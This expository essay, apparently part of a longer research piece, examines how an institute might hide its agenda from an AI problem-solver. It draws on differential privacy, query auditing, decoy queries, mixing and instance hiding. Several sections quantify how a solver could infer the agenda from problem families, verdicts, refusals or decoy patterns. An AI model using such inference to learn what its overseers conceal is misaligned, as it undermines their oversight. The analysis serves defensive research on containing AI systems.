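Batching the problems and removing the clock don't change what the problems contain or how the institute judges the answers. The families can still carry 4,000 bits a year, and the verdicts about 3,170. Sorting each batch by family would hide the order within it and lower the ceiling for the families to about 1,580 bits. But in the earlier example with two agendas, the solver needs only a tally, so five weekly batches of 20 would reveal as much as 100 separate problems.

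Returning the verdicts only once a week wouldn't necessarily help either. In the example where four choices among eight schedules were enough to identify the agenda, the solver could offer all four sets of schedules in one batch.

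## Budgets for cumulative disclosure, from query auditing to differential privacy

The institute might also try to limit how much its problems and verdicts reveal in total. Database researchers worked out such limits for organisations that hold records about people and want to publish statistics without exposing anyone. These researchers first had to learn that individually harmless answers can expose someone when combined.

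*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a medical database that answers questions only about large groups. Somebody asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 412 and 411, Mr X has the trait, although neither number alone reveals anything about him.

### Refusing to answer

An obvious defence is *query auditing*, in which an auditor records every question and answer and refuses any question whose answer would complete a disclosure. In this case, the auditor would answer the first question and refuse the second.

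The auditor has to consider which values are possible. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example with four secret numbers and three published sums: *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. If the numbers can be anything, the sums don't determine any of them. If each number must be 0 or 1, the sums reveal all four. *z* can't be 0, because *x* and *y* would both be 1 and the first sum would be too large. So *z* and *w* are 1, and *x* and *y* are 0.

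Refusals can also leak information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, someone asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. If the largest were 7, the answer wouldn't show whose number it was, so the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The auditor would refuse if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

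Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim fixed this in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor decides whether to answer without looking at the true answer, using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The questioner knows all of these and could work out the decision alone, so a refusal reveals nothing new. But the auditor refuses more often. Once it has given the sum of three numbers as 15, it must always refuse to give the largest, even if the numbers are 2, 6 and 7, because they could have been 5, 5 and 5, and the answer would then have revealed all three.

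An institute that holds back a revealing problem acts as its own auditor. If an expected follow-up never arrives, the solver may be able to guess what it would have been. A rule that depends only on what the solver has already seen, such as a fixed maximum number of scheduling problems a month, would be safer.

### Rebuilding a database from rough answers

Another defence is to add a small error to every answer. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that small errors aren't enough. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an outsider can ask how many people in any group have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to *E*. The outsider asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*.

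Any list that fits the published answers must be nearly right. Suppose some people really have a 1 but have a 0 in the outsider's list. The true count of 1s in this group is the group's size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the published answer for the group, so it has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to people wrongly listed with a 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. With 1,000 people and answers wrong by up to 10, the outsider gets at least 960 bits right.

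Asking about every possible group in a database of 1,000 people would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs far fewer if the errors are well below √*n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. Giving too many answers that are too accurate will destroy privacy whatever method the database uses, a principle Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

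### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a paper first presented ten years earlier, add random noise to each answer. *Differential privacy* measures how well such noise hides any one person's data. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomized procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

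P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

If δ is zero, no output can change an observer's odds about the person by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an observer who starts at 50% ends up at most 52.5% sure. A positive δ allows a small chance of a larger change.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) restates the definition of differential privacy as a limit on two kinds of error. An observer trying to detect a person's data can miss it when it is present or raise a false alarm when it is absent, and can't keep both error rates low. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an observer who misses the data in only 10% of the cases where it is present must raise a false alarm in at least 89% of the cases where it is absent.

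The simplest private procedure is *randomized response*, which comes from a 1965 survey method. Each participant gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the opposite answer otherwise. The earlier criminal-record survey, which flips one answer in six, has an ε of ln 5, or about 1.6. Nobody can be sure that a participant whose published answer is "yes" has a record, but the totals can still be used to estimate how many participants do. If 40% of the published answers are "yes", about 35% of the participants have a record.

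The institute with two agendas already does something similar by accident. Each problem it poses has a 60% chance of being about scheduling under one agenda and a 40% chance under the other, which amounts to randomized response with an ε of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, per problem.

### What a thousand interactions add up to

The *privacy loss* from an output is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under one database than under its neighbour. Over a series of outputs, the losses add up. If none exceeds ε, then *k* of them lose at most *k*ε in total. This is *basic composition*, and it extends to positive δ:

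ε_total = ε₁ + … + ε_*k*, δ_total = δ₁ + … + δ_*k*.

The loss reaches *k*ε only if every output points the same way, which is unlikely because random outputs often mislead the observer. *Advanced composition* takes advantage of this. If the designer accepts an extra failure probability δ′, then

ε_total = *k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)), δ_total = *k*δ + δ′.

When ε is small, the second term of ε_total dominates, so the total grows roughly as the square root of *k*. The results below are for 1,000 interactions, each with δ = 0, and a total δ of one in a million.

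| ε per interaction | Basic total | Advanced total | Most an observer can come to believe, from 50% | Most often it can guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | about 27 | practically certain | about 94% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 1.8 | about 85% | about 56% |

The fourth column uses the advanced total and covers all but one case in a million, so it includes runs whose outputs happen to be unusually revealing. The last column averages over all runs in the worst case, which Kairouz and colleagues showed is repeated randomized response. A total of 27 therefore rules out almost nothing that a single run could reveal, while 1.8 leaves real doubt.

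The formula isn't exact, and *Advanced Composition* (Adam Smith, 2025) gives a slightly sharper version that lowers the totals to about 21.6 and 1.7. For short series, the plain sum used in basic composition gives a smaller total. Ten interactions at 0.1 come to 1 by basic composition and about 1.8 by advanced composition.

If the guarantee holds between every pair of agendas, a total of ε also limits maximal leakage to about 1.44ε bits. At 0.01 per problem, a year of problems could leak at most about 2.5 of the agenda's 10 bits, and the solver's chance of naming the agenda would rise from 1 in 1,024 to at most about 1 in 175. At 0.1 per problem, the limit is 39 bits, more than the agenda contains. The limit can be this loose because composition in differential privacy uses only a limit for each observation and assumes the worst case, as Wu, Wagner and colleagues note in *Strong Asymptotic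 Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*.

### Keeping count when questions depend on answers

Both formulas let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but somebody has to fix the number of questions and each ε in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer passes a threshold. Nobody knows beforehand how many questions that will take, so no fixed total applies. The institute has the same difficulty when it keeps revising a problem until it likes the answer.

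Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools. A *privacy filter* halts the interaction before the privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss. Each can fail with a small probability that the designer chooses.

Filters and odometers can both validly add up the values of ε used so far. Neither can validly put those values into the advanced composition formula, because an analyst who can watch the loss can stop when it happens to be high. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that grows at the same rate as advanced composition but with larger constants, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removed the larger constants. An odometer sometimes has to give a slightly higher figure because its limit must hold at every moment.

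When the noise is drawn from a bell curve, as is common, the total privacy loss grows more slowly. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) gives the rule for a related measure, μ, whose values combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A hundred interactions at μ = 0.1 then total 1, not 10. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), this is a special case in which accurate limits hold even if the analyst chooses everything along the way.

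*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) describes how a filter adds each step's privacy loss to the data holder's running total before the step runs, and blocks the step if the new total would exceed the budget. With a budget of 1, the institute could send 50 problems with a loss of 0.01 each and five with a loss of 0.1 each. But it would have to set each loss using only what the solver has already seen. If it allowed larger losses for problems that mattered to its agenda, the pattern of losses could reveal the agenda, much as a careless auditor's refusals reveal the data.

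### Tracking what the observer knows

A filter of this kind deducts from the privacy budget based on what an output might reveal, even if the actual output reveals little. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) describes 2025 work by Pan that bases the deduction on the knowledge gained from actual outputs, in a setting where each person randomizes their own data.

Mardziel, Magill and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (2011), without requiring noise. Their system estimates the questioner's beliefs as a probability for each possible secret. Before answering, it calculates how each possible answer would change those probabilities, and it refuses if any answer would raise one of them above a chosen threshold. It checks every possible answer, not just the true one, so that a refusal doesn't leak information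 about the secret.

In the earlier example with three agendas, the solver initially gives power grids a probability of 50%, and drug design and shipping 25% each. Suppose the institute sets a threshold of 70% for any agenda. The most revealing first problem, a scheduling problem, would raise power grids to 67%, so the institute may send a first problem from any family. If it sends a scheduling problem, a second scheduling problem would raise power grids to 80%, so it must stop. If it sends a graph-colouring problem first, no second problem could raise any agenda above 57%, so it may continue.

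This wastes less of the budget than deducting the same amount every time, but it depends on a correct estimate of what the solver believes. Mardziel and colleagues made the computation manageable with estimates that err towards overstating the questioner's knowledge. That doesn't help if the assumed starting beliefs are wrong, for example because the solver once saw a careless variable name. Differential privacy needs no such estimate, because its limit on the change in odds holds for any starting beliefs.

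### Choosing what to protect

Applying any of this to the solver means treating the human side as the data holder and each problem or verdict as a release. The institute must then decide what counts as one contributor, because differential privacy protects only that unit.

| Protected unit | What stays uncertain | What the solver can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | whether staff needed this problem solved | the agenda, from all the other problems |
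| One project | whether the project exists | how the rest of the institute works |
| One person | whether that person's requests are in the stream | what the staff have in common |
| The institution | which agenda it has | what institutions have in common |

Protecting a larger unit costs more. If a guarantee of ε covers one problem, a project of *k* problems gets only *k*ε.

Richter and Kusner (2026) faced the same choice in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, in a setting much like the solver's. Employees report wrongdoing to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor decides which organisation to investigate next. Like the solver, the organisation sees only a sequence of choices. It never sees the reports, but it may be able to work out who filed one if an investigation begins soon afterwards.

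Richter and Kusner protect each report with ε = 0 and a positive δ. The organisation's chance of correctly judging whether somebody filed a particular report then rises by at most δ/2, whatever it believed beforehand. If one employee files *k* reports, the bound for that employee is *k*δ/2. With δ at 0.02, one report adds at most one percentage point and ten add at most ten. Protecting a person therefore requires a limit on how many reports that person files.

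### What a randomized choice of problems costs

Suppose the institute's agenda calls for one family of problems out of the 16. It could randomize its choice by posing a problem from that family with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 15), and otherwise posing one from another family picked at random.

| ε per problem | Problems from the wanted family, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (a sixteen-sided die) | 62.5 |
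| 0.01 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 1 | 153 |
| 2.7 | about 500 |

At 0.01 per problem, the level that kept a year's total at 1.8, the institute gets almost nothing more than it would from the die alone. To make half its problems useful, it would need 2.7 per problem, which is more than that whole year's total.

Richter and Kusner similarly proved that randomized response at the moment of choosing raises the probability of picking the most-reported organisation by at most δ over a purely random choice. With 16 organisations and δ at 0.1, the probability is at most about 16%, compared with 6% for a purely random choice.

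They did find a better method, in which the auditor keeps a running count of the reports about each organisation, adds noise to the counts, and investigates the organisation with the highest noisy count. This works well when one organisation is far enough ahead that the noise seldom changes the result. The institute could do the same with its staff's requests for each family of problems, and pose problems from the family with the highest noisy count. That would hide whether any one person made a request, but it wouldn't hide the agenda, because the agenda determines which family gets the most requests.

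Verdicts are cheaper to randomize. The institute can use the schedule it prefers and send the solver a randomized verdict. At ε = 0.1, a yes-or-no verdict would be right 52.5% of the time and carry at most about 0.002 bits. The institute keeps the full benefit of the answer, though training on such verdicts would teach the solver very little. (Private training methods, which add noise to a model's updates, have a similar cost.)

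The institute would also have to divide its privacy budget between problems and verdicts. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats such a division as a value judgement, because giving some parts more of the budget makes them more accurate and the rest less accurate. All of these figures cover only the choice of family. Hiding the constants inside a problem would require adding noise to them, and a bus schedule computed with the wrong break rule is useless. Shuffling requests from many people can provide more privacy for the same amount of noise, but the constants would still be wrong.

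### Budgets that renew

An institute that uses up its budget in June can disclose nothing more in July, so practical systems often renew their budgets. In 2025 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, was drafting a way for advertisers to count the sales that followed an advertisement without tracking individual people. Under the draft, each browser gives each website a budget that renews after a fixed period. Tholoniat and colleagues (2025) noted in *Big Bird* that separate budgets don't limit what many websites can learn together. They added a shared limit for the whole browser and built it into Firefox. An institute with several solvers would also need a shared limit if the solvers could exchange notes.

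Renewing the budget each year works for secrets that expire. If the institute changed to an unrelated agenda every January, each year's budget would protect a different secret. But if it keeps the same agenda for ten years at 0.01 per problem, the advanced total rises from about 1.8 to 6.3, even though each year's account would look fine. A total of 6.3 is enough to take an observer from even odds to 99.8% certainty.

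Richter and Kusner avoid renewal by fixing the number of investigations in advance and protecting each report over the whole period. The noise they need grows only with √(log *T*), where *T* is the number of investigations, so going from 50 to 500 would raise it by about a quarter. A long guarantee can therefore be practical when the protected unit is a single report, which affects only one of the counts, whereas an agenda affects every problem the institute poses.

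### Facts about people in general

The greatest difficulty is that differential privacy by design allows some facts to be learned. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, describe the aim as learning about a population while protecting the individuals in the data. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but by their definition the smoker's privacy is intact, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

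Noise that protects individuals well can still allow accurate estimates about a population. Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question by randomized response at ε = 0.1. An observer who initially thinks each person is equally likely to have either true answer can guess any one person's correctly only 52.5% of the time. But the observer can estimate the overall share of true "yes" answers, usually to within two percentage points.

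A hospital wants population facts to get through, but Kumar and Garrabrant worry about those facts too. The bus problem's break rule stays the same whichever driver leaves the company, so sending it uses none of a budget that protects individual drivers. Yet the solver can infer from the rule that whatever works these blocks gets tired. Facts about what people generally approve of, or which mistakes they generally overlook, would get through in the same way, and that kind of knowledge would spoil an audit.

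Boreale and Paolini's *Worst- and Average-Case Privacy Breaches in Randomization Mechanisms* uses a stricter definition, under which a procedure is secure only if no output can greatly change the probability of any statement about the data, whatever the observer believed beforehand. The paper shows that this is generally stronger than differential privacy, and that the two are equivalent if the observer's beliefs treat individuals as independent of one another. People aren't independent in this sense because they resemble one another, and a model of human psychology largely describes those resemblances.

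The institute could try to protect facts about people by treating humanity as the contributor. The neighbouring database would then be Dalrymple's universe of octopus-like minds, and every problem from every institute would draw on the same budget. This would relax his test by letting an input be up to e^ε times as likely in one universe as in the other. To work out how much of the budget the bus problem uses, somebody would have to estimate how often octopus-like minds ask for one gap of 30, two of 20 or three of 15.

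## Hiding which problems matter with decoys and shuffling

The institute would lose most of its useful answers if it randomized its choice of problems. It could instead pose every problem it needs, mix in *decoys*, and throw away the answers to the decoys. A decoy is a problem posed only to hide which ones matter.

If the institute sends one real problem with *k* − 1 equally plausible decoys, the solver has a 1 in *k* chance of picking out the real one, and the institute has to request *k* answers to get the one it needs. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Web Privacy* that no block of *k* problems can reduce the chance below 1 in *k*, because an observer can always guess at random. The chance can easily be higher, because equally plausible decoys are hard to make.

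### How decoys fail

Suppose the institute draws its real problem from a distribution *p* and its decoys, independently, from a distribution *q*. By Bayes' rule, a solver that knows both distributions and sees problems *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ should give the *i*-th a probability of being real of

*r*(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *r*(*x*ⱼ), where *r*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

When *p* and *q* are the same, every ratio is 1 and every problem has a 1/*k* probability of being the real one. But suppose 90% of the real problems have limits in round numbers and only 10% of the decoys do. The ratio is then 9 for a problem with round numbers and 1/9 for any other. If only one problem in a block of ten has round numbers, the probability that it is the real one is 9/(9 + 9 × 1/9), or 90%. Over many blocks of ten, the solver's best guess is right 59% of the time, compared with 10% for perfect decoys.

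Decoys that are convincing within each block can still reveal the institute's interests if those interests persist while the decoys vary. Suppose the institute works on scheduling for months and sends each problem with nine decoys, each from a random one of the 16 families. A scheduling problem appears in every block, while each other family has a 44% chance of appearing in any one block. After ten blocks, the chance that even one other family has appeared in all of them is below 1 in 200. The solver then knows what the institute is working on, even if it can't tell which problem was real in a block with two scheduling problems.

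A weaker preference for one topic takes longer to detect. In the earlier example with two agendas, 60% of the problems concern scheduling under one and 40% under the other. If the institute adds nine decoys to each problem, each with an even chance of being about scheduling, the solver has about a 2% chance of guessing the wrong agenda after 1,000 real problems. Without decoys, it reaches that error rate after 100. The decoys therefore slow the leak tenfold, but the institute has to submit ten times as many problems.

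Random decoys only add noise, which averages out over many problems. Decoys that complete a fixed pattern would require fewer extra problems, only doubling the number sent. If the institute always sends one scheduling problem followed by one of another kind, whichever of them it needs, the solver learns nothing about the agenda from the problem families, however long it watches.

### TrackMeNot

Web users have been trying decoys since 2006. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) described TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends search engines fake queries along with the user's own. TrackMeNot's developers were responding to the US Department of Justice's request for Google's search logs, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Obfuscate*. People had downloaded the extension more than 350,000 times by 2008.

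The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It searches for random phrases from the list and gradually replaces them with words from the pages that searches return, so that the list moves closer to the user's interests. It can send bursts of related queries, as people do, and it sometimes clicks on a result.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested this in 2010 with the records of 60 people in the AOL log. They replayed each person's third month of searches on a machine running TrackMeNot, and assumed that the search engine already had the first two months of searches, made before the person installed the extension. They trained standard classifiers on that history and on 42,334 fake queries from a separate copy of TrackMeNot. The classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries on average, and misclassified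 only 0.02% of the fakes as real. They identified every real query for a few people, and fewer than 10% for others.

An observer can trust these results less as the number of fakes grows. With ten fakes per real query, more than 99% of the queries marked as real would be real, compared with about 71% with 1,000 fakes per real query. But extra fakes didn't hide any more of the real queries when Peddinti and Saxena tried five rates for one user, up to ten fakes a minute. Their best classifier found 56.25% of the real queries every time.

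The classifiers needed a sample of the user's own earlier searches. Given someone else's history, they found none of the real queries, and methods that group queries without labelled examples also failed. This is mildly encouraging for an institute that uses decoys from the first day, because its solver never sees an undisguised sample. However, these were simple tools with default settings, and Houssiau and colleagues list other attacks on TrackMeNot that used the meaning of the queries or even their capitalization.

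*CYCLOSA* (2018) reports that fake searches made from phrases in news feeds and dictionaries are easy to tell from real ones, and that fakes made from other people's past searches are harder to detect.

### Decoys for language models

The same thing happens with prompts to language models. In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the end of a prompt among alternative endings and added noise to all of them. An attacker then looked for the ending that a language model scored as most natural. For prompts made from film reviews, the attacker's success depended heavily on where the alternatives came from.

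| Source of the decoys | How often the attacker found the real prompt |
|---|---|
| Random words | 97.94% |
| Randomly sampled text | 36.25% |
| A small language model continuing the same opening | 13.53% |

These are averages over blocks with 9, 19 and 29 decoys, where random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did better against the best decoys. It found the real prompt 22.67% of the time among 9 decoys and 10.33% among 29. Adding decoys lowered its success rate but increased its advantage over random guessing from 2.3 times to 3.1 times. A stronger model would presumably do better still. Liu and colleagues tested only single prompts, so an attacker could not use interests that persist across prompts to identify the real one.

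Decoys can take less than *k* times the work if they share material. With 24 decoys that shared 80% of their text with the real prompt, processing the shared text only once made the whole block 3.86 times faster. An institute whose decoys all use the same bus network might save work similarly.

But decoys that share a network also share a subject. Houssiau and colleagues distinguish two things a user may want to hide, the topic of a query and the exact query from someone who already knows the topic. If all *k* queries in a block are equally plausible, then

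*a* × *b* ≥ 1/*k*,

where *a* is the best attacker's chance of finding the topic and *b* is its chance of finding the query once it knows the topic.

| Block of 16 problems | Chance of finding the family | Chance of finding the problem, given the family |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 16 families | 1/16 | 1 |
| Four from each of 4 families | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All bus problems, with different constants | 1 | 1/16 |

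An institute whose field is already public should probably choose the last row. In a simulation with blocks of ten, the decoys Houssiau and colleagues designed mostly fell well short of this limit.

### Hiding among other institutions

Other institutions' problems make better decoys than invented ones, because somebody really needed them solved and none of the answers are wasted. A *mix*, a kind of server that makes messages anonymous, works on this principle. It collects messages from several senders and shuffles them before passing them on, so an observer can't tell who wrote to whom.

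*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. A go-between groups prompts that differ only in their private details, such as requests for restaurants in various countries, and adds fake variants that the whole group shares. The go-between can't read the private details because they are encrypted, and it hides the senders from the company running the model. Sharing the fakes made the service up to 5.6 times cheaper than giving each user separate ones. Classifiers distinguished real prompts from random fakes with about 80% accuracy, which fell to at most 63% after a filter removed the implausible fakes. The protection fails if the go-between and the company collude.

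Long-run habits survive mixing. Danezis, in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, showed how an observer can recover them by averaging. Let *v* be the institute's own mix of problems, *u* the mix that everybody else poses, and *b* the number of problems in a batch, one of them from the institute. The average batch is then

*o* = [*v* + (*b* − 1)*u*] / *b*, so *v* = *bo* − (*b* − 1)*u*.

Suppose ten institutes send one problem each, and nine of them choose evenly among the 16 families while the tenth always sends a scheduling problem. Over many batches, scheduling makes up 15.625% of the problems, compared with 6.25% if all ten chose evenly. The formula gives 10 × 0.15625 − 9 × 0.0625 = 1, which means that all of the tenth institute's problems are scheduling problems.

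The attack is also fast. If the institute uses *m* of *N* possible kinds of problem, the number of batches required is about

*l*² [√(*m* − 1) + *m*√((*N* − 1)(*b* − 1)) / *N*]²,

where *l* is 2 for 95% confidence about any one kind. An institute that uses 5 kinds out of 1,000 and shares each batch with 49 others is exposed after about 39 batches. At 20 problems a week, that is two weeks' work.

The observer does have to know when the institute is taking part and what the others usually send. If the same institutes contributed anonymously to every batch, the solver might never tell them apart. But mixing doesn't hide what all the institutes have in common. A solver that served fifty institutes would probably learn more about human needs than one that served a single institute.

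### The shuffle model

Differential privacy has its own version of mixing, the *shuffle model*. Each contributor randomizes their report, and a trusted shuffler puts the reports in random order before the observer sees them. At ε = 1, about 27% of the answers to a yes-or-no question are false, so a batch of 10,000 contains about 2,700 false answers that help conceal any true one.

Shuffling can therefore turn a weak guarantee into a much stronger one. For *n* reports that each satisfy ε, Liu and colleagues use a bound which in its ordinary form gives

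ε′ = ln[1 + (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) × (8√(e^ε ln(4/δ))/√*n* + 8e^ε/*n*)].

For large *n*, this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The results below use a δ of one in a million. The second column is for ε = 2.7, the level at which half of the institute's problems came from the family it wanted.

| Reports shuffled together | ε = 1 becomes | ε = 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | no improvement | no improvement |
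| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.10 |

Shuffling one of the institute's own weekly batches gains nothing by this measure. The problems in a batch also share an agenda, and shuffling doesn't change their tally. Even if a million institutions shuffled their problems together, the institute's privacy loss would be 0.10 per problem. The previous section showed that this adds up to about 27 over 1,000 problems, which rules out almost nothing. The shuffle model suits surveys, in which each person reports once.

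### Fetching everything

A different line of work, *private information retrieval*, lets a client fetch one of a server's *n* records without revealing which one. Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan introduced it in 1995. With a single server and perfect secrecy, no method transfers less data than downloading all *n* records. Perfect secrecy means that any request the client might send for record 5 is just as likely when it wants record 6, or any other. The server's reply to that request has to work whichever record the client wants, so it has to contain all of them.

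Two servers that hold the same records and never communicate can do better. The client sends one server a random list of records. It sends the other the same list with the wanted record added, or removed if it was already there. Each server returns the sum of the records on its list, and the difference between the two sums gives the wanted record. Each list looks random to the server that receives it.

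With one server, encryption can hide the request from anyone who can't break it, and the reply can then be short. But the server generally still has to process every record, because skipping a record would reveal that the client didn't want it.

Goldreich and Ostrovsky's *Oblivious RAM* protects a program that stores encrypted data in memory someone else can watch. In one common design, the records sit in a binary tree. To use a record, the program reads a whole path from the root to a leaf, re-encrypts everything on it, and assigns the record to a new random path. The observer sees only random paths. With a million records, each path has about 20 steps. The overhead grows with the logarithm of the number of records, and no general-purpose design can make it grow more slowly.

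These precautions are useful even for encrypted data, because access patterns alone have exposed encrypted databases. An observer who sees which records each search returns can sometimes work out what people searched for or what the records contain. For example, records that often appear together in searches by age range probably belong to people of similar age.

Oblivious RAM has much less overhead than fetching everything because the memory only has to store data, not interpret it. The solver has to read a problem to solve it, so the institute can't get the same reduction in overhead unless it disguises the problem itself.

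### Solving a standard catalogue

For a solver, fetching everything means solving every problem in a standard catalogue, regardless of which answers the institute needs. The institute then looks up the answers it wants on its own computers, where the solver can't see which ones it uses. Printed tables of logarithms worked this way, because the people who calculated them didn't learn which entries a navigator would use.

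If the institute fixes the catalogue and its order without reference to its agenda, the problems reveal nothing about the agenda, even after many years. The catalogue still reveals what kinds of problems its compilers considered worth solving. A catalogue compiled by an outside body for many institutes would reveal less about any one of them, and the institutes could share the cost.

Whether the institute can afford this depends on how many possibilities it has to cover.

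| What the institute hides | Problems posed | Cost compared with asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 16 families it needs | one from each family | 16 times |
| The weight on split shifts, in steps of 32 | 32 | about 6 times |
| The exact weight on split shifts | 1,024 | about 102 times |
| Two time limits, each any minute of the day | about 2.07 million | about 2.07 million times |

The second row looks like a good option. Finding the weight by repeated halving would take five problems, or five weeks with weekly batches. The catalogue is also faster, because all 32 versions fit into one padded batch of 40. For some problems, the institute could ask for the whole trade-off between paid hours and split shifts, which covers every weight at once.

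The last row shows the limit of this approach, since each additional unknown multiplies the size of the catalogue and a real bus network has hundreds of them. A catalogue is practical for problems with a few coarse settings, or for standard components and materials that many institutions use. It can't include a particular city's timetable unless the institute reveals the city's network and hides only what it wants done with it.

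### Verdicts on decoys

Even perfect decoys fail if the institute gives verdicts only on the answers it needed, because each verdict then marks a problem as real. TrackMeNot simulates clicks to address the same difficulty. Houssiau and colleagues note that an observer who records clicks can mount a stronger attack than one who sees only queries.

The institute could make up verdicts for the decoys, but with nine decoys per problem, nine-tenths of the solver's feedback would be false. Its committee could judge every answer honestly, but this would reveal more about the committee. With 16 times as many problems, the most a year's verdicts could reveal would rise from about 3,170 bits to more than 50,000. The institute would do better to withhold verdicts, or to have a program check every answer against the rules stated in the problem.

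Follow-ups expose decoys too. If one of last week's ten problems comes back with a new constraint, the solver can infer that this one mattered. To prevent this, the institute would have to invent follow-ups for its decoys as well, creating whole lines of work it doesn't pursue.

A fixed catalogue has no follow-ups, but the institute will probably need something outside it eventually. Each such exception is an ordinary query that reveals as much as any other. The families of ten exceptions a year could reveal up to 40 bits, four times as much as the agenda contains.

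## Disguising the problem itself

If a problem is too particular for a catalogue, the institute can sometimes send a scrambled version and unscramble the answer. This is called *instance hiding*. An instance is one problem of a given kind with its numbers filled in.

Feigenbaum (1985), in *Encrypting Problem Instances*, asked whether you can take advantage of someone without having to trust them. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989) made the question precise in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. One player wants to know *f*(*x*) but can't compute it. A second player can compute *f* and will return *f*(*y*) for any *y* the first player sends. The first player has to turn *x* into a *y* that doesn't reveal *x*, then work out *f*(*x*) from *f*(*y*).

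### A logarithm in disguise

The discrete logarithm shows how this can work. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. With a prime as small as 11, anyone can look this up. With a suitable prime of 600 digits, calculating a power is still easy, but finding the exponent is far too slow on ordinary computers.

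Suppose the institute wants the logarithm of 9 and doesn't want the solver to know that.

1. It picks a random exponent from 1 to 10, say 7, and calculates 2⁷, which leaves 7.
2. It multiplies its target by this number. 9 × 7 is 63, which leaves 8.
3. It sends 8, and the solver returns the logarithm of 8, which is 3.
4. It subtracts its random exponent. 3 − 7 is −4, and since the remainders repeat every ten exponents, that is the same as 6.

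The ten possible random exponents turn the target 9 into ten different numbers, so the institute is equally likely to send any number from 1 to 10. The same is true of every other target. All the rows of the channel matrix are therefore identical, so the leakage about the target is zero by every measure, however powerful the solver is.

The institute needs a new random exponent for each target. If it used the exponent 7 for two targets, the ratio between the numbers it sent would equal the ratio between the targets.

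Problems like this are called *random self-reducible*. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define the property for disguises that may need several questions. From the instance *x* and a string of random bits *r*, the questioner calculates *k* new instances *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ, and then recovers the answer with a formula

*f*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*, *r*, *f*(*y*₁), …, *f*(*y*ₖ)).

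The formula must be right for at least three-quarters of the possible *r* (repetition makes errors as rare as one likes), and the distribution of each *y*ᵢ must depend only on the length of *x*. A method that works on random instances can therefore be made to work on every instance, so designers could train a solver for such a problem on computer-generated instances, without using any that a person wanted solved.

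### Why this fails for scheduling

Most of the institute's problems are harder to disguise. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. For example, "Is there a bus schedule that costs less than this?" is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed schedule and its cost. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Graph colouring and integer programming are NP-hard, and so are most versions of scheduling and vehicle routing with realistic rules.

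Abadi and colleagues proved that no NP-hard problem has a disguise that uses one solver and reveals only the problem's length, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. With buses, the first three levels look like this:

- Is there a schedule that costs less than this?
- Is there a schedule that costs less than this whichever buses break down?
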